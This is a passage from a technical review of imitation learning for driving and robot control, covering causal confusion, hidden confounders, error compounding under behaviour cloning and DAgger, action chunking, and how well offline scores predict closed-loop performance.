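Some driving benchmarks reward this shortcut. Researchers have used nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, to compare planned paths with the human driver's. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network, AD-MLP, that used the car's own motion and past path but no cameras. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of camera-based methods.

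The past path came from the human driver, so it might have leaked part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path from the inputs in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their model, Ego-MLP, received only speed, acceleration, turning angle and a driving command such as "turn left". It still did about as well as UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based systems. The table gives averages over plans for the next one, two and three seconds.

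| Planner | Distance from human path | Planned collisions | Plans that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with its speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

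A network without cameras can score well here because 73.9% of the data shows a car driving straight ahead, when continuing as before is usually right. The last column, a measure that Li and colleagues added, reveals a failure that those scores hide, since Ego-MLP's plans ran into the road edge more often than either camera system's.

The last two rows come from changing VAD's inputs. Blanking every camera moved its planned path only 9 cm further from the human's on average, although object detection failed completely. Li and colleagues conclude that planning was largely unaffected, which is true of the distance, but the collision rate rose by more than half, so the cameras were helping VAD avoid collisions. The worrying result is that the distance score depended so little on seeing the road. VAD's strong response to the speed reading is weaker evidence of confusion than it looks, because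 a car's speed helps determine where it will be in three seconds, and a good planner should respond to it.

*DriveE2E* later ran AD-MLP in a closed loop, where it succeeded in only 1% of tests. AD-MLP also had the largest open-loop error of the models tested on that benchmark's more varied scenes. Harder recordings can therefore expose this shortcut without a closed-loop test.

### When the human knew something the agent cannot observe

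In the brake-light example, the true cause was in the image, but the network used something else. If the true cause is missing from the agent's inputs, no choice among those inputs will fix the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars, but not the brake lights of the car in front, which the human driver could see. Those lights are a hidden confounder because they influenced the driver's action and also affect whether it is safe.

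In one constructed example, a driver has two possible actions, and the right one depends on both the traffic and the lights. The driver always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. An agent that observes only the traffic can reproduce exactly how often the driver takes each action in each traffic situation. But because it doesn't see the lights, it can't reliably choose the right action on each occasion, and its average reward is 0.5.

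In that case a decision-by-decision agreement score would also be about 50%, so the evaluator would notice the problem. The score might not reveal a hidden cause that matters less often. If the lights on the car ahead change the right action in one decision in 100, an agent that ignores them can match the human on the other 99 and still make a mistake every time that car brakes unexpectedly. More recordings from the same drone would not help, because they would not show the lights either.

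Zhang and colleagues also prove when imitation can work for a single decision, given a diagram of which variables influence which. The agent must observe a set of variables that accounts for every link between the human's action and the outcome, other than the action's own effect. A hidden influence on the human is harmless if it is connected to the outcome only through the human's action. Ordinary behaviour cloning meets the condition if the agent observes everything the human used and no other hidden factor influences the human's action. The weak point in practice is the diagram, which someone has to draw from knowledge of the task.

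Sometimes other inputs can replace the missing one. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to car horns and an agent with no microphone. Cameras covering the front, back and side show everything that determines whether a horn sounds, so the agent can match the driver's performance. Without the side camera, no policy does better than chance. To test whether a series of decisions can be imitated, they check each decision on the assumption that the agent will make all the later ones. A later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake irrelevant. In other cases, each decision passes when checked on its own, but the series still can't be imitated.

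Recorded actions can also contain disturbances that the human did not intend. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) models the recorded action as the intended action plus noise, such as a gust of wind. The same noise may already have affected recent states, so it correlates with what the agent observes, and behaviour cloning learns part of it as if the human had meant it. The paper's method adjusts the policy until its errors average zero given only the history up to k steps earlier. If the noise lasts fewer than k steps, that older history can't predict it, and only the intended action remains. The method assumes that the noise is added to the action and that there is a known limit on how long it lasts. If k is large, the older history is a poor predictor of the present and the method weakens.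 It also can't recover what the human knew, only the best guess that the history allows.

### When an agent treats its own actions as evidence

A hidden cause creates a further problem for agents that use their own past actions as input, as language models do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) starts with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and applies the same calculation to its own choice, it predicts a prize with certainty (P(prize | action) = 1), although the true chance is 50% (P(prize | do(action)) = 0.5).

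The second example shows how this can make a mistake persist. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the rest pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows the best machine and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and loses. The loss should multiply the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by a third (0.25/0.75). But if the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, that choice multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together these double the odds, so losing on machine 3 makes the model more likely to choose it again. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, this model settled on the wrong machine twice. When the calculation treated the model's choices as interventions, which removes the factor of six, the model picked the best machine in 14 of the last 15 rounds across three runs.

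A software agent could make the same mistake. People usually delete a folder after checking that they have a backup, so in recordings of their work a deletion is good evidence that a backup exists. If the agent deletes a folder without checking, it may later act as if there is a backup.

Ortega and colleagues show that more recordings can't remove this error in general, even if they include every possible sequence of events. Training can remove it if the expert says what they would have done after each of the agent's own actions, much as in DAgger. The error is small when the observations already reveal what the expert knew. Evaluators should therefore worry most about tasks where people act on knowledge that never appears on the screen.

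### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

The first test is to mask or randomise suspect inputs, especially those that could reveal the human's recent actions, such as the previous command, earlier frames or the dashboard. Swapping in a value from another recorded moment is often better than blanking the input, because a blank may be unlike anything in the training data. If scrambling the camera images barely changes the agent's actions, the agent is barely using them. An evaluator can also score only the decisions where the human changed action. In the brake-light table, there are 100 such decisions, and the light rule matches the human in none of them.

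This test needs only computer time, but it can miss shortcuts that nobody suspects and shortcuts that the agent can also take through another input. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* reports that agents commonly recover past actions from earlier observations even when those actions are not an input, so scrambling the previous command alone might have no effect. Retraining without the suspect input is more thorough but requires another training run. Researchers can't rely on the agreement score to choose which version to keep, however, because removing the history from the Grand Theft Auto networks worsened their predictions but improved their driving.

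The second test is to change one input, keep the rest fixed, and compare the agent's action with an answer chosen in advance. For example, the agent should brake when a pedestrian is added while the brake light is off, but not when the light is turned on and the road is empty. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a physical version in which a robot had to pull a book from a shelf. The right direction depended on whether another book lay on top, but in the demonstrations each direction occurred more often with one background colour. When tested against the colour associated with horizontal pulls, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%.

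Interventions require realistic edits or staged scenes, and someone who knows how the agent should respond. They miss combinations that nobody tries, and an extreme edit can cause a failure that is weak evidence about normal use. For example, when Li and colleagues set VAD's speed reading to 100 metres per second, its plans ended up an average of 208 metres from the human's path.

The third test is to query the expert on states where candidate policies disagree. De Haan and colleagues trained policies that relied on different inputs, ran a mixture of them to collect states, and asked the expert about the states where their actions differed most, since states where all the policies agree can't help to choose between them. A pedestrian with the light off is a useful state to ask about because the two rules lead to opposite actions. On MountainCar and Hopper, this approach found the right causes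 with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards.

The test requires the expert's time and a safe place to run the candidates. It can't detect a mistake that all the candidates share. It was also ineffective on the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues say this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward. A person may also answer differently when judging a still image than when driving.

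The last test is to run the policy in a closed loop and measure the outcome. This needs a good simulator or exposes people to risk, and rare failures may take many runs to appear. It can also miss causal confusion if the misleading correlation still holds during the test. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes sat in fixed positions nearby. The robot succeeded in 89% of runs with the irrelevant cubes present, but in only 23% after they were removed.

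### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues also proposed a way to build a policy that uses only the true causes. They treat the observation X as n separate features and write each guess about the causes as a list G of n ones and zeros, where a one means the feature influences the expert. The policy is π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]), where X ⊙ G replaces the value of every feature marked zero with zero. They vary G at random during training, so a single network f learns a policy for every possible list.

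The search then chooses among the lists by querying the expert or running policies. When it runs policies, it runs the one for a single list, records the total reward, and updates a weight for each feature according to how well the policies that used it performed. It then tries lists with highly weighted features more often. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of runs were enough to find the true causes and recover most of the lost performance. On Pong and UpNDown, the search matched an agent that used the same compressed images but had never seen the planted number.

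With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible lists, or about a billion for the 30 features used in Pong. Estimating one weight per feature makes the search manageable but assumes that each feature's value can be judged separately. The features must also separate causes from nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed MountainCar's three features together, the average reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The search can't find a cause that is missing from the agent's inputs.

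Other remedies are narrower. Wen and colleagues penalise a network for retaining information about the previous action beyond what the next action reveals. This discourages the network from copying its previous action and requires no new runs, but it would not remove the influence of a misleading background colour. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) instead has the agent simulate the results of several actions before choosing one. In a test where the previous action was a nuisance variable, this raised the average return on a simulated walking task from 2,052 to 3,891, compared with 4,585 for the expert. The method needs a simulator while the agent is operating, and it slows the agent's reactions.

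### Results from 2025 and 2026

Chen and colleagues applied the search over lists to their cube-passing robot and called the result Causal-ACT. Without the irrelevant cubes, its success rate was 82%, up from 23%. Causal-ACT searches over ordinary image features, and Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that these need not be separate. That removes one of the original method's requirements but makes the search much larger. There are 153,600 features, so the algorithm can try only a tiny share of the possible lists. A randomly chosen list gave a success rate of 48%. The search also depends on reward from actual runs, so it can reject a misleading feature only if relying on it hurts performance in those runs.

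A simpler approach did slightly better. Training the original robot policy on scenes with varying numbers, positions and colours of irrelevant cubes gave 91% when scenes with few cubes were as common as scenes with many. It gave 34% when every training scene had six cubes and only their positions and colours varied. Varied demonstrations can work very well, but the developer has to guess what will change once the robot is in use.

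Researchers still disagree about how much harm it does to give a policy past observations. *BPP* (2026) reports that adding them often makes robots perform worse, and that copying is only one of the misleading patterns involved. It therefore gives the policy only a few meaningful past frames. *Workspace Models* (2026) also warns of copying and causal confusion, and adds that robot data are usually too scarce for learning from complete histories.

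Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found less harm from long observation histories than earlier studies had. In simulation, they trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, a common type of robot policy that produces actions by gradually removing noise, with histories of up to 80 observations. With a suitable network design, longer histories did no harm on an easy lifting task. On two harder tasks they hurt performance when data were scarce, but the harm shrank as demonstrations were added. A different, widely used design often failed badly with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier results. Agarwal and colleagues suspect overfitting, and say that nobody has yet rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

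More data can help whether the agent has overfitted or learned a shortcut. In the brake-light example, further recordings would include more of the rare decisions that separate the two rules, and some of de Haan and colleagues' confounded agents did catch up after many more demonstrations. When a longer history lowers closed-loop success, the held-out agreement score helps to tell the two problems apart. The agent has probably overfitted if agreement also falls, and has probably learned a shortcut if agreement rises.

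## Working out how errors grow when the agent acts

An agent that responds to the right causes still makes mistakes. Once it is in control, one mistake can take it into situations the human never faced, where it can make more. The agreement score puts an upper limit on the resulting harm, but that limit is often too loose to be useful.

### The chance of leaving the human's path

Suppose the agent and the human are both deterministic, so each has one fixed action for every state. They start from the same place on two copies of one road, with the same traffic and the same chance events. Their trips are identical until the agent first chooses differently from the human. The probability that the agent leaves the human's path is therefore the probability that a human trip contains at least one situation where the agent would have acted differently.

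The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of disagreement, averaged over the T decisions of a human trip, is ε, so the sum is Tε:

Pr[the agent leaves the human's path] ≤ Tε

If leaving the path adds at most K units of harm to the trip, the expected extra harm is at most K times that chance:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + KTε

One decision does at most 1 unit of harm, so K is at most T, which gives the limit J(π\*) + T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) established this quadratic growth in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. The growth is quadratic because, in a task twice as long, the agent has twice as many chances to make an error and up to twice as much time to do harm afterwards.

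K does not always grow with T. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) considers tasks that either succeed or fail, so the total cost is 0 or 1 however long the task lasts. This makes K 1 and the limit Tε.

### The running example

For the agent that matches the human on 99 of 100 decisions, over tasks of 100 decisions, Tε is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the limit allows the agent to leave the human's path on every task. The limit on harm, T²ε, is 100 units, which is the most harm that 100 decisions could do anyway, so a score of 99% doesn't rule out even the worst outcome. To guarantee from the score alone that the agent leaves the path on no more than 1% of tasks, the evaluator would need 99.99% agreement.

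The true chance depends on how the mismatches are spread over the trips.

| Where the 1% of mismatches fall | Trips with no mismatch |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every trip | 0% |
| Independently, at random | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% |
| All in one trip out of every 100 | 99% |

All three agents have the same agreement score, but an evaluator can tell them apart using the same recording by calculating the share of trips with no mismatch. For deterministic policies, this share estimates how often the agent would follow the human's path from start to finish. It takes no extra work to compute, and anyone who reports agreement per decision should report it too.

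How much harm an error causes depends on whether the agent can recover from it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the quadratic growth using an agent that can never recover from a mistake. If errors are independent, the agent makes its first one at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and then loses that decision and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The table shows the expected number of lost decisions for an error rate of 1%.

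| Decisions in the task | Chance of at least one mismatch | Average decisions lost | Limit (T²ε, or T if smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 39% | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 63% | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 87% | 114.3 | 200 |

Making the task five times longer, from 10 decisions to 50, makes the average loss about twenty times larger. At 100 decisions the agent loses 37, whereas the agent with the same score that sorted 100 unrelated letters lost at most one.

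### A case that reaches the limit

Ross and Bagnell showed that the quadratic limit cannot be improved in general. In their example, as Ross and colleagues later summarised it, the agent's expected harm is (1 − εT)J(π\*) + T²ε.

An example with a fork in the road gives the same formula. The human always turns left at the first decision. The agent turns right on a share Tε of trips but agrees with the human in every other situation the human meets. Averaged over the T decisions in a trip, its disagreement rate is Tε/T = ε. The agent has learned nothing about the road on the right because nobody recorded it, so in the worst case every decision on those trips does 1 unit of harm. On the other trips, the agent does as much harm as the human.

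In the running example, Tε is 1 and the agent turns right every time. It still matches 99 of 100 recorded decisions, but when it is in control, it does the maximum harm on every trip.

Harm can grow quickly even if the agent sometimes recovers by accident. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of an agent that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In testing, the agent receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last answer. If the answers are yes or no, and one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it, an agent with a 1% error rate gives about 29 wrong answers in a sequence of 100.

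### How DAgger changes the training data

DAgger, the method in which an expert labels situations that the learned policy produced, works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the recording.
2. The developer runs that policy and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
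5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

Suppose the first policy drifts 40 cm to the right on long bends. The expert labels those images "steer left", so the next policy's training data includes examples of how to recover from that drift. Pomerleau had to guess which shifted images a network would need, whereas DAgger collects them by running the current policy. In early rounds the expert can make some of the decisions, because a very poor policy would otherwise mostly encounter situations that no later policy will reach.

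To prove that DAgger works, Ross and colleagues treat each round as a turn in a repeated game. The developer commits to a policy, situations then arise, and the policy's loss is how much it disagrees with the expert in them. If the loss function is bounded and strongly convex, retraining on all the data so far keeps the average loss close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the policies must then do about that well in the situations its own actions lead to. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. If no policy the developer can choose matches the expert in the collected situations, even the best policy in hindsight is poor, and DAgger inherits its errors.

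### Why recoverability matters

An agent that rarely disagrees with the expert in the situations it reaches can still be unsafe, because one wrong action might be a disaster. A mistake is more recoverable the less is lost when a competent policy takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues measure this loss with u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert makes every later decision.

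Their proof replaces the expert with the agent one decision at a time. Consider a trip in which the agent makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Letting the agent make one more decision changes the expected cost only if the agent disagrees with the expert at that moment, and then by at most u. After T replacements the agent is making every decision, and the changes add up to:

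J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Here ε is the rate at which the agent disagrees with the expert in the situations the agent itself reaches. Suppose that rate is 1% in the running example, and a single mistake adds at most u = 2 units of harm if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra harm is then at most 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2 units per trip. If a mistake can send the car over a cliff at the start, u is close to 100 and the limit is again 100 units. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* likewise finds that querying the expert does not improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case.

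The linear limit requires both a small u and a test in the situations the agent itself reaches, so an ordinary offline score is not safe to use in this formula even when the task is recoverable. A human can easily steer back from 40 cm off centre, so u is small. But an agent trained only on driving near the centre may not know how to do this, and may keep making mistakes that the human would have stopped making.

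DAgger also requires someone to let an unfinished policy act. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, add that people find it hard to give quick, accurate steering commands when those commands have no effect on the car. Giving answers to a software agent in a disposable copy of a computer should be easier, because the person can pause before each one. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a way to reduce the number of queries by combining them with existing demonstrations, and gives an example where the combination needs less data than either source alone.

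### The best case for behaviour cloning

Foster, Block and Misra argue that behaviour cloning is much better than the quadratic limit suggests. They prove that the number of demonstrations needed for a given level of performance need not depend on T at all. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result in a convenient form. For a deterministic expert, the loss in expected reward is at most a constant times

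R × log(|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of policies the developer is choosing among, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and R is the largest total reward a trip can earn.

A simple case shows why T is missing. Suppose a developer has a million deterministic policies, one of which is the human's, and picks one that matches every decision on 1,700 recorded trips. A policy that would leave the human's path on more than 1% of trips has less than a 0.99¹⁷⁰⁰ chance of matching all of them. Across a million candidates, the chance that any such policy matches every trip is under 4%. The calculation counts whole trips, so the result is the same whether each contains ten decisions or ten thousand.

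Several conditions have to hold:

- The total reward at stake must not grow with T. This suits a mathematics problem that is right or wrong at the end. If every decision can do 1 unit of harm, R is T and the guarantee grows in proportion to T, though that is still better than T².
- The set of policies must contain the expert's. An agent without a microphone cannot represent a driver who reacts to horns.
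- The developer must train with log loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. Added up over a trip, log loss measures how well the policy predicts the whole trip.
- The size of the set must not grow with T either. If the developer trains a separate policy for each decision, log |Π| grows in proportion to T and the horizon comes back.
- The expert must be deterministic for the error to fall as fast as 1/n. For an expert who sometimes varies, the general guarantee falls only as 1/√n.

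These results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. The quadratic limit applies when the error rate per decision stays the same as trips get longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of recorded trips. Longer trips supply more labelled decisions, so the error rate per decision can fall as T rises.

The theorem is therefore about how much data training needs, and it doesn't turn a test score of 99% into a limit on harm. The developer with a million policies ends up with one that stays on the human's path on at least 99% of trips. The agent in the running example agrees with the human on 99% of *decisions*, but it might leave the path on every trip. A developer who cites the theorem in support of an agent should show that the theorem's conditions hold and report the share of held-out trips with no mismatch.

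### When the expert is noisy or out of reach

Real demonstrations often break these conditions. Sriraman and colleagues study an expert who makes a random error with probability η at each decision, and a developer who wants an agent as good as the expert would be without errors. They prove that learning from recordings alone then requires roughly (1 − η)^−(T+2) times as many trips, where T is the number of decisions per trip. For 100 decisions, the factor is about 2.8 if the expert errs 1% of the time, 187 at 5%, and 46,000 at 10%. At the higher rates, almost every recorded trip contains an error, so the agent has few error-free trips to learn from.

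Asking the same noisy expert what to do in each situation the agent itself reaches avoids this explosion. The number of trips the agent must make then grows no faster than T². Sriraman and colleagues also tested language models on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with 20% of the expert's answers corrupted, and on school mathematics problems with an erratic teacher model. Their interactive method did much better than offline training on both tasks, but only about as well when the expert was reliable.

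Results are similar when the agent cannot represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained agents with limited observations to copy an expert that could observe more, and varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. It reports that behaviour cloning's losses depended strongly on the horizon, and DAgger's less so. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the agent could represent the expert's policy. Together, the experiments suggest that long tasks are hard mainly because the agent cannot represent the expert's policy, not because it has too few demonstrations.

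A better loss function may not stop errors from growing when the agent acts. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, when the learner's set of policies does not include the expert's, training on one prediction at a time can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows with T. An efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better in the worst case, though the paper leaves open whether access to the expert would help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, sensibly advises developers to look for the cause of a failure in the data's coverage, the length of history, the training choices and the shift in situations, rather than in supervised learning itself.

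### Continuous actions

The argument from the first disagreement works for clicks and words, but not for steering angles. An agent almost never reproduces an angle exactly, so it departs slightly from the human's path at every step. Evaluators therefore measure the size of the error, or count any angle within a tolerance as a match.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors in this setting can grow much faster than T². They construct tasks in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes a larger error in use than the error achievable on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. The result covers any method that learns only from the expert's recordings. It holds even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance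 fades exponentially.

Errors can grow even in a stable system, where the effect of each push fades over time. Suppose the effect shrinks by 10% at every step. If the agent's actions are always 2 cm off, it ends up no more than 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 cm from where it should be. But the agent chooses its next action from its displaced position, where it may be wrong by more than 2 cm, and the larger error displaces it further.

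The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations. Each system has an expert that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. In a one-dimensional version, x is a car's distance from the centre of the lane and u is the steering correction (not the recoverability number above). One car's next position is 0.5x + u, and the other's is 0.5x − u because its steering works in reverse. If nobody steers, x halves at each step, so both cars return to the centre.

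Suppose the agent has learned u = −0.8x, which is right for the first car. In that car, the next position is −0.3x, so errors shrink quickly. In the second car, the next position is 1.3x, so a displacement of 1 mm grows to 2.6 metres after 30 steps. If both experts stayed almost exactly in the centre, it would be hard to tell the cars apart from their recordings, and an agent with the wrong rule would have only a tiny error on them.

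In this simple version, the agent could stay safe by never steering. Simchowitz and colleagues rule this out by building their systems in two dimensions, so that doing nothing keeps both systems steady but matches the demonstrations poorly. Any smooth policy that matches the expert well then destabilises one of the two. In their simulation of such a system, applying no control or random control gave larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

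This is a worst case, and other steering tasks may not behave this way. Still, a small average steering error is not enough to rule out a large failure, even in a stable system.

### Ways to avoid exponential growth

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread out enough. Demonstrations that start from many positions show how the expert corrects errors in each direction. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) obtain such data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during the task. The noise pushes the system off course, and the recording captures the expert's corrections. They prove that a fixed amount of noise in every direction is enough, without the repeated rounds that DAgger needs. On a simulated running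 robot, this simple method did about as well as more elaborate ones.

Action chunking changes the agent instead of the data. The agent predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before the next observation. During the chunk, it can't make its displacement worse by reacting to it, and a stable system has time to settle. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast, low-level controller moves the hand to the position the policy specifies.

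The proof may also not apply to more complex policies, because it covers only smooth policies that respond to the current state, with any randomness independent of that state. Diffusion policies, whose randomness can vary with the state, performed better in the simulation than a standard network, and chunking improved them further.

If the system is unstable without control, like a broom balanced on a hand, none of these changes to the policy is enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can then grow exponentially under any method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations. The developer has to obtain different data, for example by adding noise, or let the agent practise.

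### The dispute over action chunking

Almost every recent large robot policy uses chunks of actions, but researchers disagree about why they help. One popular explanation is that chunks leave fewer decisions, and so fewer chances to go wrong. A trip of 100 actions in chunks of 10, for example, has only 10 decisions. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to stability.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the first explanation with delayed policies. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy, one at every step, but bases each on an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates on simulated tasks.

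| Tasks | Ordinary, one action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household-style tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better, so having fewer decisions can't be the main benefit there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation helps because the robot had accumulated less error when it was taken. People also pause, for instance to check their grip on a drawer handle, and an older observation helps predict when the pause will end. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the gain from chunking, but choosing the delay at random recovered most of it. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking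 policy also acts like a group of slightly different predictors whose errors partly cancel.

In their analysis, chunks and delays help equally. For smooth, deterministic systems, either one reduces the worst-case growth factor from about 2^T to (k + 1)^(T/k), where k is the length of the chunk or delay. If T is 100 and k is 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 26 billion, which is a huge improvement but still doesn't assure safety.

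Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on the human's memory. Their policies could observe only the last two frames. When the policies learned from people, they did best by carrying out several actions before looking again. When they learned from a scripted expert that used no more history than they had, they did best on all four simulated tasks by looking again after every action. On one task, assembling a table leg, adding pauses and hidden plans to the script restored the advantage of carrying out more actions between looks.

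On that task they also tested whether growing errors were responsible. They ran three rounds of a DAgger variant, in which a person marked where each failed run went wrong and the scripted expert supplied a correction from that point. This hardly changed the best chunk length. Adding data beyond 200 demonstrations made little difference. With only 100, chunks helped even with the simple scripted expert, which suggests that growing errors matter most when data are scarce. Giving the policy a longer history removed the need for long chunks. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-history policy succeeded 93.2% of the time while acting on fresh observations, and the best short-history policy succeeded 90.6% of the time with chunks of six actions.

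No single explanation fits the evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on Tool Hang even when the expert used no memory and the agent could observe everything. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this experiment used too little data, or that its demonstrations had a hidden pattern because they included only the successful runs of an expert that succeeded about 70% of the time. Lazzati and colleagues found little relation across the Libero-90 tasks between how much the human relied on memory and how much chunking helped. The Libero tasks have 50 demonstrations each, so growing errors may matter more there than in Zeng and colleagues' larger data sets.

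Although the dispute is unresolved, evaluators can already conclude that a score applies to an agent only together with its settings. On several Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that acting one step at a time and acting in chunks gave about the same error on held-out demonstrations but very different success rates. Zeng and colleagues report that changing how many actions the same trained network carries out before looking again can change success by tens of percentage points, even though its agreement with the human on the next action stays the same. Longer chunks also carry a risk that the score doesn't measure, because a robot that looks again only once a second may take a full second to notice a hand in its way.

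### Placing a task in one of three regimes

To judge how much errors are likely to grow, Spencer and colleagues sort tasks by whether the agent can represent the expert's policy and whether the expert's recordings include the situations the agent will reach.

| Regime | Can the agent represent the expert's policy? | Do the recordings include the agent's situations? | Limit on extra harm from behaviour cloning |
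|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls towards zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, at least occasionally | MuTε, or T²ε if smaller |
| Hard | No | No | T²ε |

M is the largest ratio of how often the agent meets a situation to how often the expert does. If the expert is 30 cm off centre on 1 decision in 10,000 and the agent on 1 in 2,000, the ratio for that situation is 5. If no other ratio is higher, an agent that disagrees with the expert 1% of the time in the expert's situations disagrees at most 5% of the time in its own. With u at 2, the limit in the running example is 5 × 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 10 units, compared with 100 in the hard regime. Nobody can calculate M from recordings alone, because someone has to run the agent to learn which situations it meets.

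In the Goldilocks regime, the developer can use a simulator instead of asking the expert more questions. Spencer and colleagues propose ALICE, a family of methods that run the agent in simulation to find the mix of situations it encounters, then adjust training on the existing demonstrations to suit that mix. Under suitable assumptions, this removes M and makes errors grow linearly again. In the hard regime, the demonstrations don't cover some of the situations the agent encounters, so the developer has to ask the expert again.

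They place the standard imitation-learning benchmarks of the time in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well. Success on such a benchmark is weak evidence about a car that has learned to keep braking because it was braking a moment ago. They attribute that failure to covariate shift rather than causal confusion. Their analysis also assumes unlimited data, so an agent with few demonstrations can fail even in the easy regime. For continuous actions, the evaluator still has to check whether the system is stable.

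A developer can sometimes move a task to an easier regime. Lane keeping is hard if every recording shows a car in the middle of the lane and the network cannot copy the driver exactly. Recording some recoveries from the edge of the lane, or adding noise to the driver's steering, brings the task closer to the Goldilocks regime. Better recordings help less with a software agent that might delete the only copy of a folder. They can make the mistake rarer, but u stays high because nobody can undo the deletion.

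## Comparing offline scores with closed-loop driving tests

The theory of error growth bounds the worst case, but a particular agent may do much better. To see how well offline scores predict driving in practice, researchers test the same models on recordings and in closed loop, then compare the scores. The results range from almost no relation to a correlation of 0.9. Much of that spread comes from differences in the models and closed-loop scores the studies used.

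### How to run the comparison

The evaluator starts by choosing the models. Several should resemble the candidate, because the correlation between offline scores and closed-loop results depends on the models as well as on the metric. If half of them can barely steer, almost any offline score will separate them from the rest, and the correlation will be high even if the score doesn't distinguish between two good models.

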